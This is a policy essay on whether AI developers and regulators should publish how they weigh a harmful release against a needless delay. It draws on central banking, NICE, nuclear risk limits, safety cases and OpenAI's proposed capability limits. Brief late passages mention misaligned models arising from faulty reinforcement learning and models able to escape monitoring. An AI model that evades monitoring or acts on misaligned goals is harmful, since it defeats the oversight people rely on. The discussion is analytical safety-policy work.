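*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives some reason to worry about the second response. It models an AI race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. Publishing a weighting reveals little about a company's capabilities, but publishing a lean reveals more, since rivals can see from an expected delay when they will face less competition. The pauses of 2026 offer little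 evidence about how rivals respond, because each lasted only days or weeks, too short for another company to change its plans.

A bold weighting could instead give competitors an excuse to take more risk. Some companies already let competitors' behaviour affect their own safeguards, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. If every company matched the boldest one, standards would fall only to that company's level, but they would keep falling if companies kept overestimating how bold the others were. If each round of matching overshot by 10 percent, the risk that companies accepted would nearly double in seven rounds. Published weightings could slow this decline by making it harder for a company to exaggerate its rivals' recklessness.

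### Who gets to change the weighting?

Interest groups fight over published weightings. In one calculation for an air-pollution plan, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued the lives of people over 70 at 37 percent less than those of younger people. Groups representing older Americans called this the "senior death discount", and in May 2003 the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, said the agency would stop using it. People may disagree about whether this was special pleading or a public correction of a bad value judgement, but the groups could object only because the agency had published the figure.

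Governments also change inconvenient figures themselves. American officials use an estimate of the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide when they weigh the costs and benefits of regulation. It was about $50 under Barack Obama, between $1 and $7 in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden. Trump's officials counted only damage inside the United States and gave less weight to future harm. An administration that disagreed with the estimate could change it, but critics could see which assumptions had changed and argue about each one.

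A target can be changed once it becomes hard to meet, as happened in New Zealand. Under a 1989 law, the government could dismiss the head of the central bank for failing to meet an agreed inflation target, which was then a range of 0 to 2 percent. Inflation rose above that range in the mid-1990s. The governor, Don Brash, kept his job, and after the 1996 election a new coalition widened the range to 0 to 3 percent. The government and the governor had to publish the new agreement, so voters could at least see that the target had changed.

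An AI company can revise its framework on its own authority, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that seemed to have weakened over time without a clear justification. Without a record of what changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something new or become less willing to keep its promise.

### What makes a statement costly to abandon?

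A statement is more believable if the speaker would be penalized for lying or changing course. *When and how much to talk*, a Federal Reserve working paper on monetary policy, concludes that imprecise announcements are meaningful only if it is possible to "tie" the central bank's hands, which can greatly reduce its flexibility. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cases where lying is penalized as a middle ground between cheap talk and statements that listeners can verify. In 2026, AI companies faced possible penalties from regulators, investors and critics.

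The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers. On 30 September, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the FTC was investigating both companies. The investigation had begun in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that on 14 October the FTC sent each company a document request more than 50 pages long. It demanded records of security incidents and safeguards, and marketing materials, which would let the FTC compare what the companies promised with what they did. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A demand for evidence does not mean that the FTC has found a violation.

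On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The FTC has also proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons. Under it, the FTC would consider what companies imply to consumers as well as what they state outright.

These laws can be used against a false factual claim, such as a promise to test every model with outside experts, but they are much less useful against a false weighting. If a company announced that it considered a wrong release 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the FTC would struggle to prove that its executives thought it was 20 times as bad.

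### Liability to investors

Anthropic took on another kind of liability when its shares began trading on 19 November. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over an important false statement in its offering documents, even if it did not mean to deceive them. For most later statements, investors must show that the company lied or was reckless.

A stated weighting would probably count as an opinion, and courts treat opinions more leniently than statements of fact. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. Courts also often dismiss lawsuits over vague corporate optimism, because they assume that no reasonable investor relies on it. In 2024, the Supreme Court held that complete silence does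 not violate the main rule against securities fraud, though a half-truth can. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has some reason to stay silent or speak vaguely.

But the risk of a lawsuit can also make a company say more. Shortly before its listing, Anthropic told investors that it had met its stricter research threshold. Its system card, published a day earlier, had covered only a single model. The duty to inform investors may explain why Anthropic told them more, but investors might also see fast progress as a selling point.

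Investors could object to either error, since a disastrous release and a needless delay can both reduce a company's value, but they care about harm to strangers mainly when it affects the share price. The FTC and the state attorneys general mainly look for claims that a product was safer than it was, so neither kind of pressure matches society's weighting.

### Do penalties make companies honest or vague?

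Critics can damage a company's reputation without going to court. On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited its decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally.

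The commercial damage seems to have been small. Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day, according to the Associated Press. Other companies could still draw the unwelcome lesson that it is safer not to make specific promises, because some of Anthropic's critics accused it of abandoning one.

California's SB 53 creates a similar incentive. A developer can't stay silent under that law, but it can write a framework that is hard to violate. According to Stelling and colleagues, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is so small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars that bad publicity would probably matter more.

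Evidence from other fields suggests that penalties and publicity can have both effects. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) found that American technology firms published more forecasts after Congress gave companies more protection in 1995 from lawsuits over them. The threat of lawsuits had apparently kept some useful forecasts private. In 1993, members of the Fed's rate-setting committee learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) found that less experienced members then prepared more thoroughly but became more reluctant to disagree. The researchers judged the gain from better preparation to be larger.

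Precise statements also have bigger effects when misread. *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (Wake Forest University, 2026) reports that markets react more strongly to news when the Fed's guidance is more precise. A developer might therefore avoid giving a figure even if it did not intend to mislead anyone.

Anthropic's August report shows both openness and secrecy. The company used one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to check a draft against internal records, and it published the resulting criticism that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also published the model's criticism that Anthropic had removed every detail of an incident that would have been especially informative about its models' alignment, though readers still do not know what happened. Anthropic published this embarrassing material while preparing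 to sell shares, so the prospect of liability did not stop it.

If penalties applied only when a company was less cautious than it had promised, companies would be safest promising less caution. A company that considered a wrong release 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal might publish a ratio of 20, so that no future decision could break its promise. Readers would have to treat the published figure as a minimum, and they could not tell that company from one whose true ratio was 20.

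## Should labs and regulators publish a weighting, and in what form?

A company that publishes no weighting still has to decide how much evidence of safety it needs before it releases a model. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that nobody can make that kind of decision without a view of how bad the possible mistakes are. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on what would happen if the hypothesis were false. For example, people should want far better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

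Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists can avoid the value judgement by reporting only a probability and leaving the decision to others. Rudner had already answered this objection. A scientist who reports a probability of 2 percent has accepted the claim that it is 2 percent, again on incomplete evidence.

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that such judgements arise well before anyone calculates a probability. In one of her cases, groups of pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats fed dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of cancers. A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous, which favours strict regulation. AI testers face a similar choice when a model gives half of a useful answer about a pathogen and they must mark it dangerous or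 safe.

Douglas argues that values can properly affect how much evidence someone demands, but cannot count as evidence. A company that dreads a catastrophe may therefore run more tests, but needing revenue does not justify lowering its estimate of the danger.

If Rudner and Douglas are right, a company that stays silent is hiding a judgement it makes anyway. But their argument does not show that the judgement is a stable number. A board could be strict in March and lax in June because different people attended the meetings. Such a board would have to agree on a weighting before it could publish one.

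### What would outsiders gain?

A published weighting would help outsiders see whether a company's decision changed because of its values or its evidence, which they cannot tell from the decisions alone. If a company withheld a model in March and released it in June under the same weighting, its estimate of the danger must have fallen, and outsiders should examine the new tests. If the company had instead lowered the weight it gives to the harm, they should ask why.

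English health care offers some evidence that a published ratio helps. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which treatments the health service should fund, for many years used a public range of £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. Helen Dakin and colleagues (2015) found that a treatment's cost per healthy year alone predicted 82 percent of NICE's past decisions, and that a treatment had an even chance of approval at about £40,000, well above the stated range. Outsiders could therefore see that NICE was more generous than it said. But NICE had made hundreds of similar decisions, with costs and benefits that researchers had measured in trials, and AI developers have no comparable record of decisions or measurements.

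A published weighting would also make public some arguments that companies now settle in private. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, recalls that the first draft of its Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the highest level of risk. A senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI added a commitment not to release such a model. The public knows about this exchange because Saunders described it after he resigned.

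### Objections to a figure

Some of the harms and benefits may have no common scale. A wrong release could help someone kill thousands of people, while a wrong refusal could delay a medicine or leave small firms open to hackers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and to harms that nobody can quantify, and frontier AI involves both. A company still has to choose, but it can do so without a general exchange rate between harms and benefits, just as someone can choose between two jobs without knowing how much salary an hour of interesting work is worth to them in general. The lack of a common scale is therefore a stronger objection to a single ratio for every model than to a weighting for one decision.

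A ratio such as 50 to 1 also looks more exact than any board's judgement is. The company could publish a range instead, but a range wide enough to reflect the board's uncertainty might be too wide to settle the hard cases.

Other critics question a company's right to choose a weighting for the public. OpenAI's leaders partly agree. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that "people, institutions, and societies" should shape the future, not only AI companies. A company that publishes a weighting could seem to claim that right, and legislators might adopt its figure because no other is available. But the company already chooses a weighting even if it doesn't publish one, and critics can't dispute a figure they haven't seen.

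Some people think catastrophic risk should have a fixed limit, whatever the benefits. *Open Problems* gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

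These limits still involve a trade-off, because none of them is zero. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year and a fault occurred as often as the limit allows, it would bring down an aircraft about once every 20 years. Society accepts that risk because it prefers to fly. Someone who refused to trade any safety for any benefit could never release an AI model, since no test can reduce the probability of catastrophe to zero.

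Britain uses a fixed limit and a weighting together. Between the two nuclear limits, an operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking every safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has suggested that a cost is grossly disproportionate if it is more than about 2 times the harm for low risks to the public, or about 10 times for high ones. An operator facing a high risk should therefore be willing to spend up to £10 to prevent £1 of harm. This published weighting applies only to risks already below the fixed limit. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement, though it would have far less evidence about whether a model's risk was nearer 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

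### People who have said where they stand

Saunders writes that he fears the consequences of action more than those of inaction, and that this is the right attitude when a failure cannot be undone. He wants developers to have "overwhelming evidence of net benefit" before they impose significant risks on others. One critic of his principles objected that if the benefits had to be ten times the harms, most honest developers could never do anything that might cause serious harm.

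The investor Marc Andreessen takes the opposite view. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". Like Saunders, he ranks the risks without giving a figure.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying technology by more than ten million years. A delay would postpone or prevent an enormous number of lives that people could live in space, but it would lose only a small part of a future that could last for billions of years, while extinction would lose all of it. The figure depends on giving possible future people the same weight as living ones. If only people alive today count, a delay of a century would be nearly as bad as extinction, because almost all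 of them would die before the benefits arrived.

The economist Charles Jones showed in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) that the extinction risk worth accepting also depends heavily on the value of becoming richer. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and society chooses when to switch it off. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after four or five years, at a risk of about 4 percent. Two people who dread extinction equally could therefore disagree about AI because one expects to gain more from being rich.

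OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, also ranked two outcomes recently, writing that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control (quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This is less cautious than it sounds, because it implies only that losing control is worse than going without superintelligence. If it were only slightly worse, the cut-off would be just under 50 percent, so someone could agree with the statement and still go ahead with a 49 percent chance of losing control.

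### Which form?

A company or regulator could publish its position in several ways, and could combine them.

| Form | What readers learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence, as the Fed used from 2000 | Which error is the greater danger, and when that changes | Nothing about how much greater it is |
| Ratio or range | The cut-off | Meaningless unless both errors are defined |
| Separate lines for each harm | Which danger decided the matter | No rule for adding them up |
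| Published dissents | Whether colleagues disagree about values or evidence | People may avoid dissenting in public |
| Later review | Whether the estimates and reasons were sound | Disasters are too rare to test most estimates |

Dissents could be very informative, but only if dissenters give reasons. The Fed names its dissenters, but they hold secure, senior posts, whereas a junior safety researcher who opposed a release could lose a promotion. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise. Before acting on any consequential decision, a company would record the decision, who made it and who challenged it. The public would see the decision-maker's name and whether anyone had objected, but only an outside supervisor would see the objectors' names. The company would also publish how many decisions changed after a challenge.

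Disasters are rare, so a review of outcomes could take years to expose a careless estimate. A careful company could also have a disaster through bad luck. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the decision itself: whether the company disclosed the evidence, admitted its uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. If reviewers judged only results, decision-makers might behave like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

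The proposed review would begin after serious harm or signs that the process had failed, so a company that withheld a harmless model would rarely have to explain its decision. Reviewing both released and withheld models on fixed dates would correct this.

### A specimen statement

The following statement combines most of these forms.

An imaginary developer, Example Labs, might publish this statement about its model Heron, with all figures invented: "On 1 March, we decided to keep Heron limited to 400 vetted organisations. We will decide again by 1 June. In our weighting, a general release that does more harm than good is 30 to 60 times as bad as withholding a beneficial one for three months. We count losses to everyone, including people who never use our products. We put the probability that a general release now would do more harm than good at 4 to 8 percent, so our assessed balance is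 that insufficient caution is the greater danger at present. Nearly all of this probability comes from cyberattacks. We apply a separate fixed limit to biological weapons, and Heron is below it. While we wait, about 9,000 organisations that have asked for access will go without it. Our next change is more likely to widen access than to narrow it, because we expect a better misuse filter in May. Two of our seven committee members voted for a general release. They accepted the weighting but put the probability of net harm below 1 percent. We expect outside testers to get past the new filter in fewer than 5 of every 1,000 attempts."

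An outsider can calculate that the company's cut-off is between 1.6 and 3.2 percent. Even its lowest estimate of the danger is above that range, so its decision is consistent with its weighting. Example Labs should release Heron in June if the new filter lowers the estimate to 1 percent, but not if the estimate stays at 4 percent. If the estimate is 2.5 percent, the statement does not determine whether to release. Readers can also tell that the two dissenters disagreed about evidence, because anyone who used the same weighting and a probability below 1 percent would vote for release.

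They cannot predict from the statement whether the filter will work, or what Example Labs would do if a rival released a similar model in April. They also cannot check the estimate of 4 to 8 percent, which the company could have adjusted to suit its decision. The forecast helps a little, because outside testers can measure by June whether it was right.

Readers could also easily misuse the weighting. It compares a release with a three-month delay. If the company had to choose in June between releasing Heron and withholding it for six months, the delay would do roughly twice as much harm. The same values would then give a ratio between 15 and 30 and a cut-off between 3.2 and 6.3 percent, so an estimate of 3 percent would justify a release. The weighting also doesn't apply to Heron's successor, which might be able to do much more damage.

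### Safety cases

Safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that OpenAI now uses, were already common in other industries. Britain made oil companies submit them for offshore platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments an AI developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, the safeguards would stop it, it would behave well even without them, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

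A safety case would supply the reasoning behind the probability, which the specimen lacks. But the cut-off for "safe enough" has to come from somewhere else, and a safety case deals only with the danger of going ahead. People can also write one to justify a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

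A weighting and a safety case serve different purposes, and a developer could publish both. Outsiders who disagreed with a release could then say whether they disputed the argument or the cut-off.

### Publicly chosen failure rates

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that before anyone tests a system, a public authority should choose the highest failure rate it will accept and define the conditions the system must cope with. Testers would then calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate, and the system would pass only if that limit was below the chosen rate. Levy and Perl compare this to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society tolerates in return for mobility. They consider an explicit choice "more honest" than an implicit one, and do not want developers to make that choice.

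One example is a car's automatic brake. Testers add glare, scratches or noise to images of pedestrians and record how close the system comes to a wrong answer. They use the spread of those scores to estimate how often the system would fail. An earlier study found that the method came within 1 percent of the exact result on networks small enough to calculate it.

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes far more testing. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average. Under this formula, showing with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below δ takes at least ln(100)/(2δ²) test images, even if the system never fails. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, that is about 2.3 million images. For the aviation limit of one in a billion, which Levy and Perl adopt for the brake, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A formula designed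 for tests with no failures would still require about 4.6 billion images for the aviation limit.

The method is even less suited to decisions about releasing a frontier model. It measures random faults and excludes deliberate attacks, which were the main worry about Claude Mythos Preview. It also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but language models' scores often don't when the input text contains random typing errors. A maximum failure rate would work better for a narrow product with a clear definition of failure, such as the brake. Even there, it limits only the error of approving an unsafe product, since a regulator could set it so low that no useful product passed. It is still useful for frontier AI to separate the two tasks, so that an authority chooses the cut-off in public and other people measure the risk.

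### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on AI's abilities instead of on its risks in *People must remain in control of the future*. The proposal calls for building smarter AI to speed up science and medicine, but also for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. In a comment published under the same title, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

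The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the actual next word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. A better model that gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors how advanced its models were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed perplexity as a good candidate for one of several measures.

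Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in return and praised loss as a research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets them out:

- Loss does not register what a model learns afterwards, in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
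- A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as able.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an idea of how much a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight models that reason before answering, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially if companies had no other way to improve their models.

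Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Better measures would make a limit harder to evade, but they would not show where to set it. OpenAI left open where to set the first limit, and choosing that point requires a weighting of two errors, delaying useful models with a limit that is too low and letting dangerous ones through with a limit that is too high.

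### Who should choose?

A statement about each major release, like the specimen, suits a company best because the company knows its own test results and makes a few large decisions a year. Because a company can publish such a statement without anyone's permission, Rosenbacke and colleagues make publication the first of three steps. The second would be a contract that lets an outsider stop a release, and the third would be a law. The company's weighting would govern only its own decisions, within legal limits.

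A regulator applies one standard to many companies, which need to know it before they spend years on a product. The regulator should therefore publish a stable rule, such as a fixed limit for catastrophic risks and a range of weightings for lesser ones. It should also report how many of the models it delayed turned out to be harmless, because those delays hurt companies and their customers but not the regulator.

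An elected body should at least approve the regulator's weighting, as elected bodies set central banks' goals, because any weighting weighs some people's losses against other people's and no test can show which ratio is right. Legislators may be unwilling to write a number into law, but they could order the regulator to propose a range and defend it in public. *Open Problems* mentions proposals to consult the public on how much risk is acceptable, for example through panels that represent different groups.

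Elected politicians can come under pressure too. In December 2025, as part of a deal with the United States over drug prices, the British government agreed to raise NICE's range to between £25,000 and £35,000. Because the old and new figures were both public, supporters could argue that patients would get more new medicines, and critics that the health service would have less money for everything else.

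No national legislature represents everyone whom a frontier model could harm. A strict weighting in one country would give it little protection from a dangerous model allowed in a more permissive one, and people in countries without AI companies have no vote on either choice. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when one is needed. Its members would have to agree on when slowing down does more good than harm, and they could weigh the two errors very differently. A poor country that hopes AI can make up for a shortage of doctors may mind delay more than a rich one.
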